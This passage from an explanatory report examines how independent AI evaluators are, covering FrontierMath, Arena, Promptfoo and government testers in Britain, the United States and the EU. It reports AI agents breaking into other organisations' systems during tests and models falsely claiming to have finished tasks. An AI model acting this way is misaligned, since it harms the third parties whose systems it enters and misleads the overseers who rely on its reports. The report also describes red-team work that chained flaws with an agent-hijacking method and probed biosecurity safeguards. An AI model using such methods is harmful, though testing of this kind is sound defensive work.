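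Finally, an evaluator needs someone to notify when a developer ignores a serious finding. METR's public account of its March pilot mentions no agreed procedure for this, and METR did not need one because Anthropic quickly fixed the problem. Charnock and colleagues propose that the evaluator first go to a named senior employee accountable for the response, then to the board or a similar body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. In exceptional cases, the evaluator would take a largely unredacted report to the government. They concede that companies may be less willing to volunteer for an arrangement that includes this last step. The most serious findings are therefore the least protected, because a company can refuse to agree to that step until a law requires developers to admit assessors.

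## Benchmarks and test tools with developer money

Most people know AI evaluation only as a score in a headline. The score usually comes from a benchmark, a set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers, which lets anyone compare models by how many they get right. A leaderboard ranks models by their benchmark scores or by people's votes on their answers. Developers compete for high places because customers, journalists and investors use rankings to tell similar products apart.

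A developer can gain an advantage from a test without anyone falsifying a score. If it pays for the questions, it may get to see them. If it can try many versions of a model in private, it can publish only the highest score, even if that score was partly luck. If it buys the company that makes the test, it gains power over what future versions measure.

### The questions that OpenAI owned

The research group Epoch AI released the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. According to Our World in Data, which republishes the scores, a model gets one point for a correct final answer and no partial credit, and only 12 problems are public. Epoch kept the rest private so that developers could not train their models on them.

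On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had set a record on the test. The public learned only then that OpenAI had paid for the test, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

A month later, Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had access to the questions and solutions, except for a held-out set of 50 that was still unfinished, for which it would receive only the questions. Epoch could test any company's model on the problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. Models from Google or Anthropic could therefore be scored on problems that OpenAI had seen and their own developers had not.

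The contract also barred Epoch from naming OpenAI publicly without its permission. Epoch asked before the November launch and received permission shortly before the o3 announcement, so for about six weeks the benchmark looked like the work of a nonprofit with no stake in the results. Epoch could have postponed the launch until OpenAI agreed.

The contract did not stop Epoch from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was sponsoring their work, but many of them did not know. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post by an Epoch contractor, reported that contractors usually had the impression that the questions would stay fully private and that only Epoch would run the test. Epoch admitted that it should have been more systematic and open with them. Its director, Jaime Sevilla, later wrote that it had told only the contributors who asked. Some mathematicians might have refused to help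 OpenAI, or asked for more money, if they had known.

Epoch had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train its models on the problems. This promise was narrow, because a developer can learn a lot from a private benchmark without training on it, for example by testing several training methods and keeping the one that scores best. An OpenAI researcher wrote that the company had not used the problems to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all. That would rule out such use for those models, but readers had to take his word for it, and no competitor had the same opportunity to learn from the problems.

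OpenAI's exclusive access to FrontierMath also hurt the company. In Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025), Sevilla wrote that this access had "diminished confidence in FrontierMath results for OpenAI models". A company with a real breakthrough in mathematics would have benefited more from a test it had never seen.

The held-out set is a partial remedy. If a model scored far better on the other problems than on the 50 whose solutions OpenAI lacks, readers would have good reason to suspect that the solutions had helped it. But OpenAI has the 50 questions and could pay mathematicians to solve them.

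Exclusive access also gave OpenAI an advantage in spotting mistakes. In June 2026 Epoch issued a second version of the benchmark, which by then had 350 problems. According to systems-analysis.ru, Epoch had corrected 135 of them and removed 12, together 42% of the original problems. When Epoch's answer key was wrong, OpenAI could have found out why its model's answer was marked incorrect, while other developers saw only a lower score. Epoch lists a data audit of FrontierMath among its 2026 projects with OpenAI. It makes sense to involve the one company that knows the problems, but outsiders would trust the corrections more if a second developer had taken part.

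Epoch has since changed its rules. It promises to tell every contributor about industry funding and data access before they start, and to name sponsors when it releases a benchmark. It will keep ownership of future benchmarks and offer AI companies equal access, either by publishing the problems or by selling access to any company on the same terms. These rules address most of what went wrong, but they don't apply to FrontierMath, which still belongs to OpenAI.

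Developers are still customers of Epoch AI, whose *Funders* lists model evaluations for Google DeepMind and xAI, a small pilot for Anthropic, and further work for OpenAI on a newer set of open mathematical problems. Before accepting a project, Epoch asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it publishes. The list gives no amounts for this work, so readers cannot calculate how much of Epoch's income comes from developers. The stated donations total about $50 million since 2022. About $48 million of that came from Coefficient Giving, including $22.7 million in October 2026. If that foundation stopped giving, Epoch would have far more trouble replacing it than replacing OpenAI.

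### How Arena became a company

Arena's users write the questions, so it has no answer key that could leak. A visitor types a prompt, reads replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and a group called LMSYS launched the site as Chatbot Arena in May 2023. LMSYS (2024) described it as an open-source project that had collected more than 800,000 votes on over 90 models.

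The founders turned Chatbot Arena into a company, LMArena, in April 2025. Maginative's *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company* reported that they had not settled on a business model but were considering charging developers for evaluations. In May, LMArena announced $100 million in seed funding, led by the venture capital firm a16z and the University of California's investment arm. It promised a neutral platform and said that commercial needs should never compromise community trust or good science.

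In September LMArena began selling AI Evaluations, a service that gives developers and other companies detailed analysis of how users respond to their models. Roof and Drew named OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft as customers in *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*. Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* that annualised revenue had reached $100 million by June 2026, more than triple the December figure. In October the company, now called Arena, raised a further $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion.

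### Private tests and *The Leaderboard Illusion*

The strongest criticism of Arena appeared in April 2025, before Arena had a product to sell. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) analysed about two million votes involving 243 models from 42 developers. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They began the study because Arena seemed to be showing Cohere's model to users less often than rival models, and academics at Princeton, Stanford, MIT and other institutions joined them.

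"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that some developers could test many unreleased versions of a model at once on Arena under anonymous labels, then publish a score only for the one they chose to release. It counted 27 private versions tested between January and March 2025 by Meta, which was preparing to release Llama 4, and 10 by Google. Meta had another 16 on Arena's ranking for models that interpret images. The paper found no private tests by academic laboratories.

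Arena turns votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method also used to rank players in games. It gives each AI model a strength, and model A's chance of beating model B is A's strength divided by the sum of both strengths. If A is twice as strong as B, it should win two votes out of three. The method assumes that the votes for each model are a fair sample, and picking the best of several attempts breaks that assumption.

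Suppose a developer tests ten equally good versions of a model, each in 100 votes against an equally strong rival. Each version will win 50 votes on average, but the luckiest will typically win 57 or 58. If the developer publishes only that result, its model looks clearly better than the rival. With 3,000 votes for each version, the best of the ten will win only about 51.4%.

The gain from private testing depends on the number of votes and on how much the versions really differ. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points, which on Arena's scale means winning about 57% of votes against an otherwise equal model. Arena replied that the researchers had chosen the spread between versions arbitrarily. It estimated that a developer testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes would gain about 11 points, and that this gain would disappear as new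 users voted.

Singh and colleagues also ran an experiment on the real site, submitting two identical copies of a small Cohere model without telling Arena. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Arena correctly pointed out that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was statistical noise. But a developer that can choose between noisy results will choose the higher one, and most readers of a leaderboard look at the order and not the margins.

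Noise cannot explain all of the advantage. Cohere submitted two different versions of a larger model, both of which it considered good candidates for release, and they scored 1,097 and 1,059. New votes might not close that gap, because users may really have preferred one version. Arena thinks this is a benefit, since a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. That argument holds if the voters' favourite is also the better model for other purposes.

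Meta's high-scoring Llama 4 entry turned out to be a version customised to appeal to human voters, not the one the public could download. In a statement quoted by Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, Arena said that Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers", and it promised to update its rules. Willison was disappointed by Arena's reply to the paper. He thought it had skipped the most interesting point, that developers could quietly discard their lower scores, because those scores would have shown the public how reliably each company builds good models.

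### Unequal exposure

Arena also decides how often each model appears. On their busiest days, single models from OpenAI and Google appeared in up to 34% of votes, compared with at most 3.3% for the start-up Reka. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data on the site and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, received 29.7% between them. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to give users a better experience.

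That is a sensible way to run a free website, but each time a developer's model appears, the developer also gets another prompt from a real user. About 7% of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January. To see how much such data could help, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model, replacing part of the usual training data with Arena data in two of them. Against a Meta model of similar size, the version with no Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons and the version with 70% Arena data won 49.9%. The 70% version did slightly worse than the one with no Arena data on a general knowledge test, so it had learned to please Arena's users without becoming better overall.

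Arena objected that this experiment used 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge instead of human votes. This makes the exact figures less reliable, although Arena had published those prompts as a close match for its users' preferences. Arena was more convincing about how much developers gain from repeated testing, while Singh and colleagues had the better argument about who had the opportunity to do it. Arena said that any developer could submit as many versions as Arena's system could handle, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere. But it also promised to state in future that developers could test several versions, which suggests that the rule had not been obvious to everyone.

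### What Arena changed

Arena now records changes to its method in a public *Leaderboard Changelog* and has published its ranking code and part of its data. The April 2026 version of its policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires a developer that offers a model on the site before release to confirm in writing that the same model will be released publicly. Arena removes the score if the two differ, which directly addresses what Meta did.

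In October 2026, Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, fully adopted one of the five recommendations that Singh and colleagues had made.

| Singh and colleagues recommended | Arena's policy in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including private ones | Arena gives developers the private results and lets them withdraw an unreleased model during testing |
| Set a public limit on private versions, such as three at a time | Developers can test several versions, as far as Arena's system allows |
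| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | Arena can retire models that are unavailable, outdated, or both worse and more expensive than others, with no quotas |
| Show models more often when their ranking is uncertain | Models usually have equal chances of appearing, with adjustments for accuracy and user experience |
| List every model removed | Arena keeps a public list of retired models |

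In 2025 Arena said it would mark a score as provisional only if the developer had privately tested more than ten versions in parallel. It now marks the score of any model it tested anonymously before release as provisional until enough new people have voted. This removes most of the benefit of a lucky result. Developers can still learn from dozens of private attempts which style of answer wins votes, and Arena still gives them the conversations from those tests.

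A limit on private versions would now cost Arena money. Its paid service covers models awaiting release, and its chief executive acknowledges that income depends on how much customers use the service. When the service launched, LMArena promised to rank all public models by the same method regardless of commercial interest. Outsiders can use the published code to check how Arena turns votes into scores, but they can't see the private tests. *We are committed to transparency*, a stricter policy from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, caps income from commercial AI developers at 10% of the total and commits FAR.AI to publishing the actual share. Arena could hardly accept such a cap, because it sells mainly to those developers.

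Arena's investors also have interests in the results. Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures led the October round, and Lightspeed had also invested in Anthropic and Khosla in OpenAI. Researchers found that Moody's favoured companies its investors owned. Nobody has shown this of Arena, and its investors' stakes in rival developers may partly cancel out. But Arena has begun to make judgements that depend more on its own choices. According to UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*, it has added a preliminary ranking for alignment that counts, among other things, false claims of having finished a task. Several models from OpenAI, a customer, led that ranking, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth. The order may be accurate, but Arena should explain how it decides what counts as a false claim, because it sells to the company whose models lead the ranking.

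### When a developer buys the test tool

On 9 March 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it was buying Promptfoo, whose software attacks AI applications to find weaknesses. Promptfoo's tools check, for example, whether a hidden instruction in a document can make an AI agent leak data. OpenAI said that more than a quarter of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, trusted these tools. It planned to build the technology into Frontier, its platform for creating AI agents, and to continue Promptfoo's open-source project.

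OpenAI and Promptfoo did not disclose the price of the acquisition. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo* put Promptfoo's earlier valuation at $86 million, after it had raised more than $23 million. For OpenAI this was probably a small purchase with an ordinary commercial purpose, since companies are more willing to use agents they can test. Many agents will be safer if the tests are already part of the platform.

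However, Promptfoo is now a less independent tool for comparing the safety of OpenAI's agents with a competitor's. OpenAI's managers decide which attacks Promptfoo's engineers study first and how quickly the tool supports a rival's new model. They could also put the best tests in Frontier and neglect the free version. None of these decisions would require altering a result, and each could have a good business reason.

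LayerLens' *The Company That Builds the Agent Should Not Grade Its Homework* argues that such purchases are leaving few independent toolmakers. LayerLens sells a competing product, and its figures are inconsistent, since it counts four of six leading vendors as captive but also says that four remain independent. It names two purchases, OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo and the networking company Cisco's purchase of Galileo. Cisco does not train leading AI models, so its ownership creates a weaker conflict of interest than OpenAI's.

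Promptfoo's open-source licence offers some protection, because anyone can inspect the published code and maintain a separate copy if OpenAI neglects it. But a testing tool goes out of date quickly as attackers find new methods, so the copy would need its own paid engineers. The licence doesn't cover services whose code Promptfoo never published, or give outsiders any say over OpenAI's plans.

Founders who want to prevent a sale to a developer have to set up a safeguard before an offer comes. They could give an independent body a special share with a veto over any change of ownership, much as Luthien has given an outside entity the power to elect its mission director. Investors would probably pay less for a company that could not sell to its most likely buyers, which helps explain why founders rarely adopt such a rule. Without one, the people in charge at the time decide, as they did when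 Goodfire turned OpenAI down, reportedly for commercial reasons.

A nonprofit has no shares to sell, but a developer can still own its tests. OpenAI owned FrontierMath's questions without owning any part of Epoch. Safeguards therefore have to cover the questions, software and data as well as the organisation. Regulators and large customers could also refuse to accept a safety result as independent if the tested company owns the tool behind it. Under that rule, OpenAI could still buy a company like Promptfoo, but it would have to find another tester when it needed outside evidence.

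## Government evaluators in Britain, the United States and the European Union

A regulator that refuses to rely on a test tool owned by the company being tested needs another tester. Britain, the United States and the European Union each have a public body that could do at least part of that work. None of the three is funded by developers' fees, so none faces the yearly renewal that worried Harrow's director. Politicians decide their funding and leadership, and may also want the same developers to invest at home, supply the civil service or cooperate with the armed forces.

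| Question | AI Security Institute (Britain) | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (United States) | AI Office (European Union) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns it? | The Cabinet Office, a government department | NIST, the standards agency of the Commerce Department | The European Commission |
| Who pays? | Taxpayers, about £66 million a year | Congress, $10 million a year | The EU budget |
| Who appoints its leaders? | The government | The administration | The Commission |
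| Who grants access? | Developers, voluntarily | Developers, voluntarily | Developers, under a legal duty since August 2026 |
| Who can stop publication? | The government, and developers as far as their agreements allow | The administration, and developers as far as their agreements allow | The Commission, which must protect trade secrets |
| What follows an unwelcome finding? | The developer decides | The developer decides | The Commission can demand changes, fine the company or order the model off the market |

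### Britain's institute and its ministers

Rishi Sunak's government founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023 to study risks ranging from bias and misinformation to catastrophe. The institute also supports the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by independent scientists. *AI oversight*, an opinion column in Mint, calls it the world's best-funded agency for testing advanced models. The institute received £240 million from the government in 2025 and has an annual budget of about £66 million, roughly ten times what METR spent in 2024.

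The government promised another £120 million in October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The trade association techUK had asked for an increase and welcomed this one in *Budget Bytes*. Companies have good reasons to want a competent national tester, since its scrutiny makes their products more credible. But the same budget included a biosecurity programme, separate from the institute, that will get up to £200 million in model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the government that runs the institute accepts gifts from companies the institute tests, even though the institute itself can refuse them.

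Much of the institute's expertise came from those companies. Its early leaders included Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, formerly of OpenAI. Such people know how developers build and test models, but they come from the small shared pool that Kalkar and colleagues worried about.

Developers give the institute access by agreement. The institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes three tiers of testing. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If the results are surprising, staff spend another week or two trying harder to draw out the model's abilities. Only a large jump in ability or a worrying result leads to the third tier, which can take several weeks and may include studies of how much the model helps real people. A developer that allows only one week of testing before a launch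 therefore rules out the third tier, whatever the earlier tests find.

The institute aims both to check companies' claims independently and to be a constructive partner to the companies. These aims are usually compatible, since a developer that learns of a weakness can fix it, but they conflict when the developer would rather keep the weakness quiet.

The institute has published awkward findings. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the institute's simulated 32-step attack on a computer network, in three of ten attempts. This was less awkward than it looks, because Anthropic was offering Mythos to companies that wanted to find security flaws in their own software. In August the institute disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic models had acted on the public internet during its tests.

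Ministers can also affect what the institute publishes. In late 2026 it wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham about the growing risks of AI. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he asked it to publish the letter on the afternoon that his office was promoting his plans for an international agreement on AI. Publishing the warning was useful to the public as well as to Burnham, but a prime minister can also keep such a letter private.

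Ministers have changed what the institute studies as well as who runs it. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said that the institute would concentrate on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The same announcement reported a new agreement with Anthropic on using AI to help the economy grow.

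Kyle maintained that the work would not change. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he said the staff were scientists, not politicians, and should not decide what counts as bias. That argument is fair for disputed speech but much weaker for a system that wrongly rejects more loan applications from one group than another, which testers can measure. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, said it was unclear who would now deal with such harms. Elected ministers are entitled to set priorities for a public laboratory, but readers of its reports should know that a risk may be missing because a minister excluded it.

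In 2026 the government moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government. The UK government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet* shows that AI strategy and the use of AI across the civil service moved there too. The move brings the institute closer to the prime minister, but also to the officials responsible for getting the government to use AI. If Harrow were part of the Cabinet Office, its colleagues might have just chosen the developer's chatbot for the whole civil service, and a finding of "substantial" help for hackers would be unwelcome.

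### Three names for the American body

The American evaluator is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and began as the US AI Safety Institute. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and shifted its focus towards national security. By late 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV.

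CAISI tests unreleased models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*. It focuses on what it calls "demonstrable risks" and studies whether hostile actors could tamper with the data used to train American systems. Its arrangements with developers are voluntary, although some states have passed laws providing for outside audits.

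CAISI's $10 million budget has not changed in three years. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that a House bill would put CAISI into law and give it $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thought it would eventually need closer to $100 million. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told Congress that testing experts could easily earn more in the private sector, and he wants to recruit them for "tours of duty". Short tours would probably attract better people than a career on a government salary, but the testers may be assessing their next employer.

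CAISI has changed leaders repeatedly. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House had Collin Burns removed as director after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, took over in April 2026 and resigned three months later. The Commerce Department gave no reason for his resignation. Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, then also became CAISI's acting director.

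Burns's past at Anthropic was a real conflict of interest, but he could have recused himself from work on its models. The administration's quarrel with the company makes his removal look less like an ordinary ethics decision. In June, two months after Fall's appointment, the Commerce Department temporarily restricted exports of Anthropic's models, following a dispute involving the company and the Pentagon. The same department was responsible for evaluating Anthropic's models and for restricting their export. CAISI's testers could guess which findings their superiors might prefer without being told. Nobody has shown that this affected a result, but a company on bad terms with the White House could reasonably wonder whether it did.

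Obernolte's bill would make CAISI harder to abolish, but preventing another sudden removal of its director would take more specific provisions, such as a fixed term and a list of the grounds for dismissal.

### Who got to test Mythos

Anthropic limited who could use its Mythos models because they are so good at hacking. The race to test them allows a rough comparison between access required by law and access that a company grants voluntarily.

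The British institute had no legal right to access Mythos but tested it with Anthropic's voluntary cooperation in April 2026, while EU bodies had little or no access, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. The European Commission tried for weeks to get access without success, The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* reported, although OpenAI was sharing its own cybersecurity model with the Commission. At the end of May, Commission officials planned to visit San Francisco to request access in person, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, promised that the Commission would obtain access, if needed, once its enforcement powers began in August, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European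 Commission access to new model*.

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to the British institute, although comparable American organisations had received it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. Anthropic did not explain publicly. Later that month, a White House office was reported to have asked both Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from the institute until American officials had tested them (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

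Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied against the restriction, and the institute resumed testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini. LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences 'likely, if not inevitable', minister warns* describes this as a reversal of a White House ban. The institute's access changed between April and September because of American policy and then diplomacy, not because of any change in its skill.

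Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, saw the Mythos 5.1 decision as the beginning of a trend, because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. He called any British strategy that relied on the institute beyond the next two years "unserious". Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, thought the decision set a worrying precedent for safety, since the British institute has more capacity than its American counterpart. The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex argued that an institute dependent on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing compulsory.

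The EU does have compulsory powers, but its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 only in September, after months of talks, and it still did not have Mythos 5.1. The possibility that the EU would use those powers may have helped the talks along, but nobody has shown that it did.

### What the AI Office can demand

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Its powers over providers, the companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market, took effect on schedule on 2 August (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

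*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that the Office's powers are meant to escalate. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Office can demand technical documents and other information. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model if that information is insufficient, or if its Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, warns of a systemic risk. It can run the evaluation itself or appoint independent experts, and it can require access to the model, including source code. Under Article 93, it can order a company to reduce a risk, restrict a model or withdraw it.

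The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would be more than €9 billion. Article 101 of the Act sets the same 3% ceiling for companies that refuse information or access, although Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1% for them.

The law also lets the Office open a structured dialogue with a company before demanding access or remedies. If the company then offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls its less formal compliance dialogues "a first tool of choice" and reserves the new powers for cases where those dialogues are not enough.

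Talking also takes fewer resources. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that the Office has more than 140 employees, with over 40 in its safety unit. Christoph cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that the Office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models alone by 2030. For now the Office buys some of its expertise, including METR's advice on loss of control. The European Commission has also sought contractors to evaluate AI agents.

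These contractors come from the same small field that developers rely on. METR advises the Office while six METR researchers work inside Anthropic. An evaluator appointed under Article 92 would have legal backing for that evaluation, but might still need the developer's goodwill for its next job. The Office could reduce this problem by hiring more permanent staff or by appointing experts who do no voluntary work for the company concerned.

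### The Code's rule on outside evaluators

The EU's AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them and attack them to find weaknesses. The Act does not clearly require providers to involve outsiders, but the Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show how they will comply, includes that commitment. Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta is the most prominent developer that has not signed.

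Signatories promise to have qualified independent evaluators test such a model in addition to their own staff. The Code lets a company skip outside evaluation if it shows that the new model is at least as safe as a suitable reference model, or if it searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. In the second case, the company must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

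Both exceptions are reasonable, but both could come to cover many cases. The company makes the first comparison between its new and old models, so its own tests help determine whether outsiders test the new one. The second exception suits a field with few evaluators, but a company's terms affect how many it can find. If a developer insists on approving every word of the report and the three best-qualified groups refuse, the Office would have to decide whether the developer "failed to find" an evaluator or drove them away. It would need to see the correspondence to do so.

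The Code also leaves the choice of evaluator to the company, much as issuers choose their rating agencies. Companies that do not sign can expect more requests for information, according to Christoph, and must show in some other way that they comply. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, has described outside testing of very capable models as an obligation under the Act. If the Office enforces that reading, companies that do not sign will still have to submit such models to outside testing.

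### The first requests

The Office first used its investigatory powers in August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. The other went to some of the most advanced developers and concerned safety. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*, it covered the access that outside evaluators receive and what companies do with the evaluators' recommendations. The Office can therefore, at least in principle, question a developer that has ignored an evaluator's report.

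In October Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests, after agents from both companies broke into other organisations' systems during tests. The Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

On 6 November the Commission asked further questions about how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The law requires companies to report serious incidents, and Virkkunen said they had sent reports. But she also said the Commission lacked an overall picture, had learned of some cases from the press, and believed the companies did not always know what their agents were doing.

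Her last point is the most troubling. A demand for documents works when a company is withholding an answer it has, but fines do little against a company that never recorded what happened, unless the law also punishes it for failing to look into it.

The companies may also dispute whether the Act applies. Some lawyers argue that it covers models on the market and not those still in testing. A Commission official replied, in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, that the Office would not apply the rules during testing but would apply them if a model escaped and affected the EU market. That reading would give the Office authority over a dangerous test only after the test had gone wrong. A court may have to decide whether even that reading is too broad.

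The Commission was considering formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, according to Bloomberg's sources, cited in Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*. Officially, it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the answers. The power to access and test a model against its developer's wishes remained unproven.

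The decision is political as well as legal. Donald Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and an investigation could worsen relations. The Commission would open the investigation, but it also negotiates trade with Washington, so some of its officials may ask colleagues who think OpenAI deserves a fine to wait until a tariff deal is signed.

### What a law cannot order

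The best-documented joint testing between a developer and governments was voluntary. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two projects that gave government evaluators far more access than a connection to a finished model.

In the first, CAISI's staff examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. Early access helped them understand the system's architecture, and they later attacked the released version. They found two new security flaws, which at first seemed useless to an attacker because of OpenAI's other protections. They then combined the flaws with a method for hijacking the AI agent, producing an attack that worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

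The British institute's project lasted longer. Starting in May 2025, its testers tried to get past OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI gave them unfinished versions of those safeguards, "helpful-only" models, its internal policy guidance and the reasoning of the models that monitor users. It also switched off some protections and the system that would have banned the testers' accounts. The teams met about once a week, and OpenAI built new test configurations in response to the institute's findings. The institute sent more than a dozen detailed reports of vulnerabilities, which led OpenAI to change its product, how it enforced its rules and how it trained its filters.

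An official with a legal order could probably obtain several of the same things, including the models and policy documents. It is much harder to order an engineer to explain on a weekly call why one filter behaves oddly, or to suggest a weak spot the official had not thought to ask about. A reluctant company can answer every question accurately without offering anything more. An evaluator that stopped at the first answer would have concluded that the two flaws in ChatGPT Agent were harmless.

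But such close cooperation has drawbacks. The public account of the project comes from OpenAI and includes the institute's view that the safeguards became substantially stronger. That view may well be correct, but it also gave the company a favourable assessment from a government body to publish on its own website. The account gives the number of vulnerability reports but little information about how serious the worst one was. OpenAI could also have ended the arrangement at any time.

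The evidence so far suggests that legal access and good relations help evaluators in different ways. Good relations helped the testers find more problems. A legal right matters most when relations break down, as they did over Mythos 5.1, because a regulator can then insist on access that an institute without the right could only request. Neither helps much if the evaluator lacks staff skilled enough to tell a good answer from an inadequate one. The AI Office also has a source that does not depend on managers' honesty, a secure channel through which developers' employees can report violations. Its value will depend on whether they trust it, which the dismissals at OpenAI may have made less likely.

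### Should evaluation belong in government?

Governments have information that no charity or company can get. Testers can better judge whether a model could help build a biological weapon if they know what real attackers are missing, and much of that knowledge is secret. Governments can also fund work that nobody would buy, such as the slow studies with human volunteers that Britain's institute can run. The institute's warnings reach lawmakers.

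The same closeness can encourage secrecy. A government that learns first about a model's hacking ability may want to use it before telling anyone else, or may fear that publishing the finding would help an enemy. An outside evaluator may annoy its host with its reports, but it doesn't have an intelligence service to consult about them.

Government funding can also bias evaluators. Even if no company pays a British or American tester, the minister responsible for it may want a mild report because he is courting a company's investment, or a harsh one because the company has criticised him. A fee creates a bias towards one client, while political control can push in either direction and reverse after an election. Political bias is therefore harder to correct for, although voters and legislators can at least question a minister in public, which they cannot do with a developer's sales staff.

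A legislature could protect an evaluator's independence at little cost by fixing the director's term, setting the budget for several years and requiring the evaluator to publish its findings by a deadline, with written reasons for any deletion. It could also keep the testers apart from the officials who promote AI. Ministers would still decide what to do about a dangerous model, as they should, but they would have less influence over whether the public learned of the danger.

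The AI Act gives the Scientific Panel, a group outside the Commission's hierarchy, a limited role in starting evaluations. The panel's warnings can give the AI Office grounds to evaluate a model, but the Commission still decides whether to begin.

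## International monitoring bodies at the OECD and the UN

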